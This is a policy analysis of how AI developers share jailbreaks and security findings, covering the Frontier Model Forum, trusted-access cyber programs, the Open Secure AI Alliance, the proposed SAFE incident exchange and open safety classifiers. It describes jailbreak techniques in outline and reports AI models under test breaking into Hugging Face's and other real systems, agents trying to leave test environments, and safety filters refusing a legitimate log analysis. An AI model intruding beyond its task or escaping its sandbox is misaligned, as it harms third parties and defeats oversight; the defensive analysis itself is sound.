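The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses of shared information. The right-hand column gives hypothetical examples of what members could do with a jailbreak sent by another member.

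| Permitted use | What a recipient could do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Search its records for the people behind the jailbreak |
| Safe development of models | Generate similar requests and train its next model to refuse them |
| Incident response | Plan what staff should do if a customer uses the jailbreak |
| Model evaluations | Try the jailbreak on its own models |
| Safeguards | Adjust its filters to block the jailbreak |
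| Safety research | Study why the jailbreak works |
| Safety guidance | Change its internal rules for releasing models |
| Monitoring and detection | Alert staff when an account sends something similar |
| Vulnerability assessments | Look for the same weakness elsewhere in its systems |

The agreement bars recipients from using the information to build a better product or win customers. This restriction matters most for capabilities of concern, because a warning that an unreleased model is dangerously good at hacking also reveals to competitors how far its developer has got. Violations would be hard to spot, since a manager who reads such a warning can't forget it when planning the next model. The forum has not published the agreement, so outsiders can't see whether it includes penalties.

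### Why the forum keeps the scope narrow

The forum calls the agreement's scope "deliberately narrow". It aims to connect the teams that build defenses against a few severe risks and give them information they can act on, which makes them more likely to keep taking part. A vaguer agreement could flood members with reports not clearly relevant to their work, or leave an important warning unread because nobody was responsible for receiving it.

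This is a good reason to limit the subjects the forum covers, and the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition also seemed to contribute the most when it kept to its own subject. But limiting the subjects doesn't explain why the forum limits its membership to six. A channel limited to jailbreaks that help with biological weapons could still have 30 members.

The forum also separates information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, which people often confuse with it. Suppose testers at a member company discover a jailbreak that gets their model to explain how to make a toxin. Telling the other members before anyone has used it is information sharing. If a customer later uses the jailbreak to plan an attack, the law may require the company to notify a government body within a set time, which is incident reporting. Meanwhile, the company's engineers carry out the incident response by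 banning the customer, fixing the filter and checking whether anyone else got the same help.

The Frontier Model Forum wants voluntary channels to handle near misses and warning signs, and legal reporting duties to cover only clearly defined, more serious events. This is because companies would probably share less if telling competitors about a near miss also required them to tell a regulator. The forum takes no part in mandatory reporting itself, according to slides it prepared for a government workshop in May 2026.

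The forum's members have an interest in this division, because narrow reporting rules would mean less work and less scrutiny for them. It also disadvantages everyone outside the forum, because a regulator that learns of a near miss can warn other developers, while information that stays in the forum's channel reaches only the other five members.

### What the channel has achieved

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The forum had also used the agreement to develop material on dual-use prompts, including guidance on how models should respond and datasets for testing them. Dual-use prompts are requests that could come from either a legitimate user or an attacker. For example, a doctor or someone planning an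 outbreak might ask how a virus becomes resistant to a drug. By May the forum was crediting the information sharing with concrete safety and security improvements across its members.

Outsiders can't check any of this because the forum hasn't published how many jailbreaks the members shared, whether all six contributed, or how quickly recipients fixed their models. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) ask the members to use the channel heavily and to publish how much they use it. Such totals would hardly help an attacker, and GIFCT already publishes the size of its database.

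*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* provides some outside evidence on how well the members protect their models. FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, found hundreds of jailbreaks for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the same attacks produced none for the two strongest models it tested. Google had been part of the agreement for more than a year by then, and the attacks combined simple techniques that were already public, so its problem was probably not a lack of information. Receiving warnings does not ensure that a developer fixes its model promptly.

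Jailbreaks that outside researchers discover may also never reach the channel. OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers for some findings on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but require them to sign nondisclosure agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that these agreements don't clearly allow a researcher to warn a second company whose model has the same flaw. The first company could pass the finding on through the forum, but outsiders can't tell whether it does. Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks does let researchers report the same flaw to other affected developers.

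### Whether anything has reached outsiders

In February the forum said it intended to try sharing information with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". There is no public sign that this pilot has begun. In May the forum was still working to include other frontier companies, and its *Publications*, which lists its output up to September, includes no announcement of a pilot. The forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress in June that building on existing channels would be faster and more effective than creating new ones (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*). That makes sense for companies that already have a channel, but a small developer usually has none for receiving warnings about jailbreaks.

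According to the forum's membership page, a small developer that wants to join must, like any other company, prove that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and commit to at least three years of financial support. It must also have a safety record, including published guidelines for evaluating risks and a review process that can delay a release.

A model can trail the leading models and still meet the capability requirement, because the forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely available for at least 12 months. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months behind, would probably qualify. The definition therefore seems to include the open-weight builders whose models pose the greatest danger, though they might fail the safety requirements. It excludes developers like the te reo Māori broadcaster, whose models pose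 little danger anyway.

Starting the pilot with other frontier companies is therefore reasonable if the aim is to reduce harm. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, would be a good candidate, because its Grok 4.5 was the other weak model in FAR.AI's tests. But the company might not act on the information it received. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed it a universal jailbreak and partly redacted evidence that the jailbreak had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

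The forum has given small developers some help, though apparently none through the private channel. By September 2026 it had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, all free to read, on subjects such as testing models and securing AI agents.

The AI Safety Fund, which the forum now manages, has paid for more practical tools. Its money comes from the forum's four founding members and several philanthropic donors. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help someone solve problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can get the questions. The fund also supported a collection of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, which was still awaiting a review for information hazards in December 2025.

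### The case for a closed club, and the case against

Members have to trust one another before they will reveal that their own models are vulnerable. The forum warns that information sharing loses its value quickly if companies fear that it will lead to penalties or lawsuits, or help a competitor. Six companies can negotiate rules and get to know one another's security teams, which would be much harder with 600. Limiting the group's membership and topics also makes it easier to comply with antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may tell one another.

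A larger group is also more likely to leak. Suppose each organization that receives a working jailbreak has a probability p of leaking it, independently of the others. With n recipients, the chance of at least one leak is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with six recipients, 63% with 100 and 95% with 300. Small developers would probably be more likely to leak than Microsoft, so the risk could grow even faster as they are added.

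A leaked jailbreak does the most damage while it still works on the strongest models, so the forum could wait until its members had blocked it and then send it to a wider group. For a model with public weights, a leaked jailbreak adds little to the danger from skilled attackers, who can already remove the refusals by fine-tuning. The risk of leaks is therefore a better argument for a delay than for excluding that group permanently. The delay would have to be fairly long, since attackers could change a leaked jailbreak slightly to get around a hurried fix.

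The strongest reason to open the agreement to other developers is that its current members need the help least. They are like developer A in the earlier example, where further improvements to A's safeguards did not reduce the harm.

One alternative is a clearinghouse that no AI company controls. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to accept jailbreaks from anyone it has vetted, judge how serious they are, and notify every affected developer at the same time. Developers would get a limited period to fix their models before the researcher could discuss the jailbreak publicly. An open-weight builder could presumably receive these warnings without joining a membership organization. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which launched in July 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance*, 2026), offers a more open way to exchange findings.

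### Sharing the lesson without the attack

The Frontier Model Forum has already worked out a compromise for sharing the results of biological safety tests. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025, recommends three levels of disclosure.

| Audience | What it should usually get |
|---|---|
| The public | The question studied, the general method, the main results and their limits |
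| Trusted networks, which can include other AI developers | Detailed methods and results, and full descriptions of how an attack might unfold |
| Those directly responsible, such as the model's developer | Specific weaknesses, private test questions and training data |

The forum can share specific weaknesses with a wider audience after the developer fixes them or after a set period, such as 12 months. This works better for hosted models than for open-weight models, whose old versions stay vulnerable however long the forum waits.

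A small developer could reasonably belong to the middle group. It might learn, for instance, that several models' filters fail when a user spreads a harmful request over many messages. It could then write its own tests for this weakness without seeing the prompts that worked on Claude or Gemini. A determined attacker could also learn something from such a summary, but would have to do much more work than with a list of working prompts.

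The forum's newest public tool offers a different kind of help. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presented a method for rating jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities. Anthropic had published an early draft of a similar framework in July. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four things:

- how much capability an attacker gains
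- how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks
- how easy it is to use
- how easy it is to discover

Suppose a developer with one security engineer learns of two jailbreaks. One takes an expert several hours to set up and produces advice that anyone could find in a textbook. The other works when a beginner pastes it in, and gets the model to write working attacks on many kinds of software. By the framework's ratings, the engineer should fix the second one first. The forum can publish the framework safely because it reveals no jailbreaks, but it is of little use to a team that has nobody to find them. The forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and is taking public comments until December 21.

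A testing service would help such a team more. The developer would give the forum access to an unreleased model, and the forum's staff would run the members' shared jailbreaks on it. They would report how often each type of attack succeeded, without handing over the prompts. An open-weight builder could use the results to decide whether to release the model. The forum would need more staff for this, and the developer would have to trust a body that its largest competitors control.

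The Frontier Model Forum said in February that it wanted to share tools that would benefit the wider field but were too sensitive to publish. In May it added that it hoped to host and distribute them. It has not announced who would be eligible to receive them.

### Using the channel against copying

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Frontier Model Forum to share information about Chinese competitors that copied their models. The technique, called distillation, trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (February 2026) uses "adversarial" for covert distillation of someone else's model, often in violation of that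 model's terms of use.

The forum's safety argument is that a student model can acquire its teacher's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole told Congress that the danger is greater when a developer then releases the student openly, because attackers can use it without any safeguards. The argument is serious because preventing a developer from copying dangerous abilities could do more good than giving that developer safeguards that attackers can remove.

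The companies also have a strong commercial reason to stop others from copying their models, since a cheap model trained on another model's outputs can take customers from the original. The agreement restricts members to safety and security uses, but the same list of suspicious accounts also helps them protect their sales. Outsiders cannot tell which purpose guides the companies' choices.

Whatever the motive, using the channel to share warnings about copying makes it harder to include some of the builders that matter most. A Chinese company that releases open weights would hesitate to report its own models' flaws to a group whose members may be investigating it for copying, and those members would be reluctant to share their jailbreaks with a company they suspect. Sharing the warnings through a separate body would at least allow the forum to cooperate with these companies on biological weapons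 risks.

Mistakes in detecting adversarial distillation could hurt small developers. The forum acknowledges that every method of distillation it describes also has innocent uses, which makes detection difficult. A university group that sends a model thousands of difficult science questions to test its reasoning might look much like someone trying to copy the model. If one company flagged the group and shared its details, the group could lose access to three leading models at once. The companies would need to let users appeal, and a company that received a warning should check its own evidence before banning anyone.

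### The planned standards body

Three of the forum's members want to go further and set common safety rules. On September 15, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

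*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies' planned body, whose name is tentative, would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration.

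Their model is FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can enforce its rules because the law requires most brokers to join and a government agency supervises it. The planned authority would have neither advantage, and its founders have not explained how it would enforce its standards. Even large companies might not join. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

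A small developer could therefore ignore the authority at first. This would change if business customers, insurers or cloud companies started asking for proof that a model met the authority's standards. A $200,000 test would be a trivial expense for Google but could exceed a volunteer project's entire budget. Rules for hosted models could also be impossible for open-weight builders to follow. For example, if the standards required developers to be able to switch off a dangerous model, nobody who published weights could comply.

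Common standards could also save small developers money. They could use an established test instead of designing their own, and a list of certified auditors would help them find a competent one. The authority could exempt models that have no dangerous abilities from testing, and charge small companies less for testing the rest. Incident reports would also help companies that weren't members if the authority shared the lessons with them.

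Small developers and open-weight builders should ask for seats on the authority's board before it adopts its first standards, so that they can help write the rules. At GIFCT, founding companies can still outvote later members after nine years. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes how large companies had read the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models, while most open-source developers had not. A company that sees the rules early can design its next model to meet them, but the others may have to make expensive changes later.

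## The Hugging Face intrusion and the open alliance that followed

Hugging Face, the main platform where developers publish open-weight models, is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested broke into part of its systems. Hugging Face first used commercial AI models to investigate, but they refused to examine the evidence. Some frontier developers already ran trusted access programs, which can help vetted defenders avoid such refusals. Less than two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, Nvidia launched an alliance to build defensive tools that anyone can run without a frontier developer's approval.

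### How Hugging Face investigated the break-in

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI tool that sorts security alerts first spotted the intruder. Investigators then needed to work out the order of events from a log of more than 17,000 actions, some of them decoys, and identify which passwords and keys the intruder had touched.

They first sent the log to frontier models through commercial services, which Hugging Face did not name. The log was full of real attack commands, so the services' safety filters blocked the requests. A filter that checks only the request can't distinguish someone planning an attack from someone who has just suffered one.

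The team then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on its own machines. AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks, went through the log in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data, and any passwords in it, inside the company.

GLM-5.2 had refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks, a trait that helps attackers as much as defenders. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and check it before they need it.

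The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects, told policymakers in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) that the defenders could analyze the attack and fix the problem only because they had open models. Hugging Face's own account supports a weaker claim, that the open model saved days. People could have read the log without it, but more slowly, and speed matters a lot when an intruder may still hold working passwords.

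Small companies might struggle to copy this. In a comment on the disclosure, one reader asked whether a much smaller model would be enough for a company without powerful servers. Another replied that four Sparks, small desktop machines from Nvidia, could run GLM-5.2 well enough for such an investigation. A volunteer project without that much hardware could rent a server, but then the attacker's data would leave the project's own machines.

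Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it when it published its account on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI's security staff had also noticed the activity, but Hugging Face was already containing it when the two teams made contact. OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access program and began helping the company use OpenAI's models to improve its defenses. This help came too late for the log analysis, where Hugging Face had needed it most.

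### What trusted access unlocks, and for whom

OpenAI's program, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with an automated identity check, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In April OpenAI added tiers for people willing to prove they work in cyber defense. The first organizations it named ranged from open-source security teams to large companies. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) sets out OpenAI's principle that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards." The program now governs access to Daybreak, OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products.

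Individuals, companies and governments apply to OpenAI by separate routes. A company applies once, through either ChatGPT or the API, and approval covers both. An employee can start the application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. Applicants must supply extra identification and describe their professional use, according to OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*.

Safety filters interrupt approved users less often. In April OpenAI also gave the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to SecurityBrief US. OpenAI had fine-tuned this version of GPT-5.4 for defensive work and relaxed some of its restrictions on cyber tasks. Users may work only on systems and data that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test, and OpenAI's other safeguards still apply. An approved investigator at Hugging Face could presumably submit the log of an attack on the company, but could not probe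 a competitor's website without permission.

These conditions suit the security team of an established company. A volunteer who maintains a popular program under a pseudonym may not want to send identification, and may have no employer to confirm the work. Academics who study attacks have also found special access hard to get. An approved defender still has to send its data to OpenAI, which some organizations with confidential records can't do. The program also covers only cybersecurity, so it would not help an open-weight builder that wanted a frontier model to check its own model's answers about dangerous viruses.

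Anthropic's Project Glasswing is more restrictive. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* reports that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. In April 2026, Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* contrasted this caution with OpenAI's plan to reach more defenders.

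The two approaches suit different kinds of flaws. If a few skilled teams fix a flaw in a popular web browser, everyone who installs the update benefits, including small developers that would never pass the vetting. But those teams won't look for a mistake in how one hospital set up its network. The hospital needs access itself, or someone who will use it on its behalf.

OpenAI plans to reach many small organizations through managed security providers, companies that look after other organizations' security. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) is an action plan from April for giving more defenders access to AI. TechInformed reports that the plan points to these providers as a way to reach hospitals, school districts and water utilities. The providers would then carry more of the responsibility for preventing misuse. Criminals can also use them to get into their clients'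 systems. TechInformed cites the security firm Guardz, which ranked the abuse of remote management tools, which such providers use on clients' computers, as the largest threat campaign against computers and other devices.

In August, OpenAI said that security companies would build its cyber models into products that defenders already use (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). On September 3, OpenAI committed $1 billion to help defenders of essential services, the same day the Center for Internet Security announced its pilot with OpenAI. The money covers subsidized access, training, technical support and partnerships, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

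Part of the $1 billion is access to OpenAI's own products. If OpenAI counts that access at full price, the program will cost it much less than $1 billion. Few small AI developers would qualify, because few run an essential service.

### How long vetting should take

Slow vetting keeps out more attackers, but honest defenders go without help while they wait. Suppose that L honest defenders and M attackers apply to a program. A fast check takes t₁ days and catches a share d₁ of the attackers, while a slow check takes t₂ days and catches a share d₂. If a day of access is worth B to each defender, and each attacker who gets in does H of harm, the slow check is worthwhile when

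(d₂ − d₁) · M · H > (t₂ − t₁) · L · B

In a hypothetical program, 995 defenders and 5 attackers apply. A one-day identity check catches two attackers, and a 30-day review catches four. The longer review keeps out two more attackers but delays each defender by 29 days, or nearly 29,000 days in total. The extra delay is worthwhile only if one attacker would do more harm than about 14,400 days of defensive work would prevent.

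That is very unlikely for a model that explains common security mistakes, but much more plausible for one that can break into a hospital network without expert help. A program can therefore use a quick check for modest abilities and a slow one for the most dangerous, roughly as OpenAI's tiers do.

H should include only harm beyond what the attacker could do with a model anyone can download. OpenAI's Sasha Baker told Help Net Security that criminals don't need the most advanced models to cause real harm. Denying them the best model may therefore not stop them. Open models trail closed ones in cyber ability by only months, so an ability that justified a month of vetting in spring might be available in a free, downloadable model by autumn. OpenAI and Anthropic should relax the vetting for each ability as open models catch up.

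Monitoring users after admission also reduces H. OpenAI acknowledges that its identity checks won't prevent all misuse, but it can still notice suspicious requests and ban the user. This is harder when a security provider sends requests for hundreds of clients through one account, because OpenAI sees a lot of attack code and may not know whose network it concerns.

Even a one-day check is slow for a company under attack. Defenders should enroll before they need help, but many small ones won't think to. An emergency route could help them. For example, an ISAC could vouch for a member that has just been breached, and the frontier developer could let that member use its model for a week to analyze logs, but not to build attacks.

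### What the Open Secure AI Alliance offers

Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance on July 27, 2026, arguing that defenders need AI they can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines. Its main example was the Hugging Face case. The alliance launched with 37 organizations, including Microsoft, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face itself, and had more than 120 by August 4. The longer list in Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* includes smaller organizations such as EleutherAI and Mistral.

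Members contribute software that anyone can use. Much of it protects companies' networks, but some would help a small AI developer directly. The descriptions below are based on Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.

| Tool | Contributor | What a small developer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Garak | Nvidia | Scan a model for jailbreaks and data leaks before release |
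| PyRIT | Microsoft | Automate red-teaming |
| RAMPART | Microsoft | Turn a red-team finding into a test that runs whenever the software changes |
| Assert | Microsoft | Write a safety requirement in ordinary language and turn it into an evaluation |
| OpenShell | Nvidia | Restrict what an agent can see and do |
| ADR | Uber | Reconstruct what an agent did, from the prompt to the outcome |

An open-weight builder could use the first four before publishing a model. Once the weights are public, OpenShell and ADR protect only the people who choose to install them. The coding company Cognition has also released an evaluation of security and alignment risks in models built on open ones. It could help a small company that has fine-tuned a Chinese model find out which of these risks the model inherited.

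The tools don't replace skilled staff. Garak might find 40 jailbreaks in a volunteer project's model, but someone still has to decide which ones matter and retrain the model. Most of the projects named at the launch already existed, according to noze's *Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026), so the alliance's main benefit for a small developer so far may be that these tools are easier to find.

### Who stayed out, and what critics said

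OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were absent at the launch, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model saved Hugging Face*. Amazon joined a week later. OpenAI and Anthropic were still not members in September, as The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* noted. Z.ai, whose model Hugging Face used for the analysis, was also not on the founding list.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three largest closed developers, had not explained their absence from the alliance when noze wrote about its launch. But all three belong to the Coalition for Secure AI, founded in 2024, and backed Akrites, the Linux Foundation's project for repairing open-source software. Unlike those efforts, the new alliance puts open-weight models at the center of defense, which may be awkward for companies that mostly sell closed ones.

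The alliance's members can give away scanners, but they don't have the absent frontier developers' records of how people misuse the strongest models. *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at Exabeam, as saying that the major frontier developers "need to be at the table". He also wanted agreed rules on who is liable when an agent goes beyond its task.

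The alliance began without much structure. In the announcement, noze found no detailed governance rules, joint roadmap, calendar or named leaders, and no first joint product from several members. This criticism is fairly credible because noze sells AI governance software and supports the alliance's aims. *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Needs One Open Home* criticized the alliance's heavy dependence on Nvidia, arguing that if Nvidia kept funding and directing the work, the alliance would recreate the reliance on one company that it was supposed to prevent. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the spread of open models, since people need chips to run them.

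Nvidia soon gave up formal control of the alliance. On September 2 the Linux Foundation announced that the alliance had moved under its governance, according to Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). A neutral host should make it easier for Nvidia's competitors to contribute, but it doesn't guarantee that members will provide staff or money.

Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research firm IDC, also raised doubts about the tools themselves, asking how anyone can validate open-source contributions when volunteers maintain so many of the projects. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that he thought code-signing, which shows who published a file and whether anyone has altered it, might help. But a signature can't show that a tool works, and a small developer that relies on a poor scanner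 could release a dangerous model with more confidence than before.

Gene Moody of the software company Action1 told Muncaster that anyone who runs a model in isolation can remove its safety controls. Attackers can do this, but most of the alliance's tools are for defenders, who have no reason to.

The alliance also has a political aim. Nvidia asked regulators to treat open models as defensive assets while the Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese ones. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the debate in Washington was about Chinese theft of intellectual property, not openness. He thought restrictions might go as far as stopping American companies from hosting Chinese models. A defender without its own hardware would then find it harder to do what Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2.

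### The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange

On August 4 the Linux Foundation published the alliance's draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which companies would report security incidents involving AI so that others could avoid the same failures. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting.

The draft invites almost everyone who builds or uses AI agents to join, including model developers, business customers, cloud companies and independent researchers. Government agencies could take part as observers without control, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Members would have to report three kinds of incident:

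- an AI system gets into someone else's system without permission
- it breaches confidential information
- it keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission

They would also report certain near misses. It wouldn't matter whether anyone meant to cause harm, or whether the operator believed the target was a simulation. This rule would cover cases like one Anthropic disclosed on July 31, in which three of its models attacked targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. One attack reached a real cybersecurity company.

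Suppose a small company asks its agent to attack a practice copy of a website, but a wrong setting sends the agent to a supplier's live site. The company would have to save the prompts and a record of the agent's actions and permissions. It would then face these deadlines, compiled from accounts in Axios and Cybersecurity Dive.

| Deadline | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the affected organization |
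| 72 hours | Notify customers whose data may have been exposed |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish preliminary facts, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevent it |
| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

This is a lot of work for a company with three employees. SAFE could reduce it by providing a standard form and a tool that saves the right records automatically. It could also ask small members for only the first notification and a short report, then have its own analysts do the rest.

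The draft is less clear about how the reports would stay confidential. The main protections in the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) are confidential reporting, independent governance and a rule that no single company controls the findings. Members would need to know who stores the reports and who can read them, since some of SAFE's analysts might work for a competitor. SAFE's records of how agents got past security controls would also attract thieves.

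SAFE would look for failures that recur in many reports and publish ways to prevent them. These could include tests, detection rules and recommended settings. After cases like the one with the supplier, SAFE might recommend blocking an agent's internet access by default, listing the targets it may access, and stopping it automatically when its permission is unclear. A small developer could copy these settings without joining SAFE.

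The exchange would have covered OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face break-in. As a member, OpenAI would have had to notify Hugging Face as soon as possible, although it could do so only once it knew what its models had done. OpenAI took some similar steps anyway, notifying the owners of other accounts its models had used and asking METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, to assess the models' behavior and publish their findings.

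SAFE deals with security incidents involving AI systems, so it would do little about people who misuse a chatbot to plan a fraud or make a poison. It would also learn little about open-weight models running on private machines unless the operator or the victim of an attack sent in a report.

### What makes aviation reporting different

The Linux Foundation cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as an example to follow. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can describe the mistake to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes the pilot's identity before adding the report to its database. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does have that power, waives penalties when a report meets its conditions. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* credits these protections for more than a million reports, and notes that nobody has ever exposed a reporter's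 identity.

SAFE has no comparable protection. Under the draft, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", so a company that saves detailed evidence for SAFE might have to hand it to someone suing it. TinyFish expects companies to act accordingly, which presumably means reporting less. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. But supporting a draft is easier than handing over embarrassing logs. The alliance also can't waive a regulator's penalties the way the FAA waives penalties for pilots.

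Removing names would protect an AI company less than it protects a pilot. Thousands of pilots could have made the same mistake, but so few companies test models capable of breaking into a major platform that readers could often guess which one had filed a report. SAFE might have to wait until it had several similar cases and then describe them together.

The comparison also mixes two parts of aviation safety. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that the software around an agent could serve as its flight recorder. Investigators use flight recorders mainly after accidents. NASA's system relies on people volunteering their own accounts, and its protections don't extend to accidents or crimes. SAFE would handle near misses and break-ins through one process, with detailed evidence and possible publication for both.

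SAFE might get more reports if it separated failed escape attempts from escapes that cause damage. A company whose agent tried to leave a test environment and failed could send a short confidential account, which SAFE would never publish individually. If the agent got out and damaged another company's systems, the full deadlines would apply. The Frontier Model Forum favors a similar division. A small developer could probably manage the first kind of report, since it would need only an honest description of what went wrong.

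### Since August

In August, OpenAI joined more than 130 other organizations in calling for a coordinated response to AI-enabled security threats, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security*. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still described SAFE as a proposal open for comment. There appears to have been no public announcement since then that SAFE has begun taking reports.

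SAFE could start with its existing members, which include cloud companies and many businesses that use agents. But the July incidents that prompted the proposal involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Unless those developers join or send reports voluntarily, SAFE would have to learn about similar accidents from the victims, who may know little about what went wrong inside the test.

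## Free safety classifiers from OpenAI and ROOST

OpenAI had not joined the Open Secure AI Alliance by September 2026, but in October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight classifier that checks text against whatever rules its user writes. OpenAI prepared the release with Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), a nonprofit that distributes free safety software. A small developer can use the classifier without joining anything, passing a vetting process or paying a fee, but needs a computer to run it on and someone to write the rules and deal with what it flags.

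### How gpt-oss-safeguard applies a written policy

Most safety classifiers are trained to match the labels that people have given thousands of texts, marking each as safe or unsafe under a policy. The classifier is not given the policy itself. If the policy changes, the developer has to retrain the classifier, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains.

With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer sends the policy along with each text. The model reasons in writing about how the policy applies, then returns a label. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with ROOST, recommends a policy with four parts. A tutoring app worried about dangerous chemistry questions might fill them in like this:

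| Part | What the app might write |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Return 1 if the message breaks this policy and 0 if it doesn't |
| Definitions | A "dangerous substance" is a poison or an explosive |
| Criteria | Asking how to make one breaks the policy, but asking why it is dangerous doesn't |
| Examples | Four to six short messages close to the line, such as "Why is chlorine poisonous?" (0) |

If the classifier starts flagging pupils who ask how fireworks get their colors, the app's owner can add a line allowing such questions, and the new rule applies from the next message on.

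The guide suggests keeping a policy to 400–600 tokens (pieces of words), although the model can handle about 10,000. Vague words such as "usually" cause mistakes, as does not specifying which rule takes precedence when two conflict. Checking several policies at once lowers accuracy a little. The developer can ask for just a digit, which is fastest, or for the broken rule and a short reason, which makes mistakes easier to trace.

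Volunteers can also use the traditional method. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski et al., 2026) describes a pair of small Polish classifiers trained on 6,885 texts. More than 1,500 volunteers supplied over 60,000 ratings, and the training took about two hours on data center chips. Recruiting the volunteers was probably much harder than the computing, so a project without a large community would find it easier to write a policy.

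### What the tests found

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers the two sizes of the model. In an internal test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model got every policy right. It also used two public sets of examples, one that OpenAI had released in 2022 and one called ToxicChat, which consists of messages to an open-source chatbot. The scores on these are F1 scores, which combine recall (the share of harmful items that the classifier catches) and precision (the share of flagged items that really are harmful):

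F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | Every policy right | F1, 2022 set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
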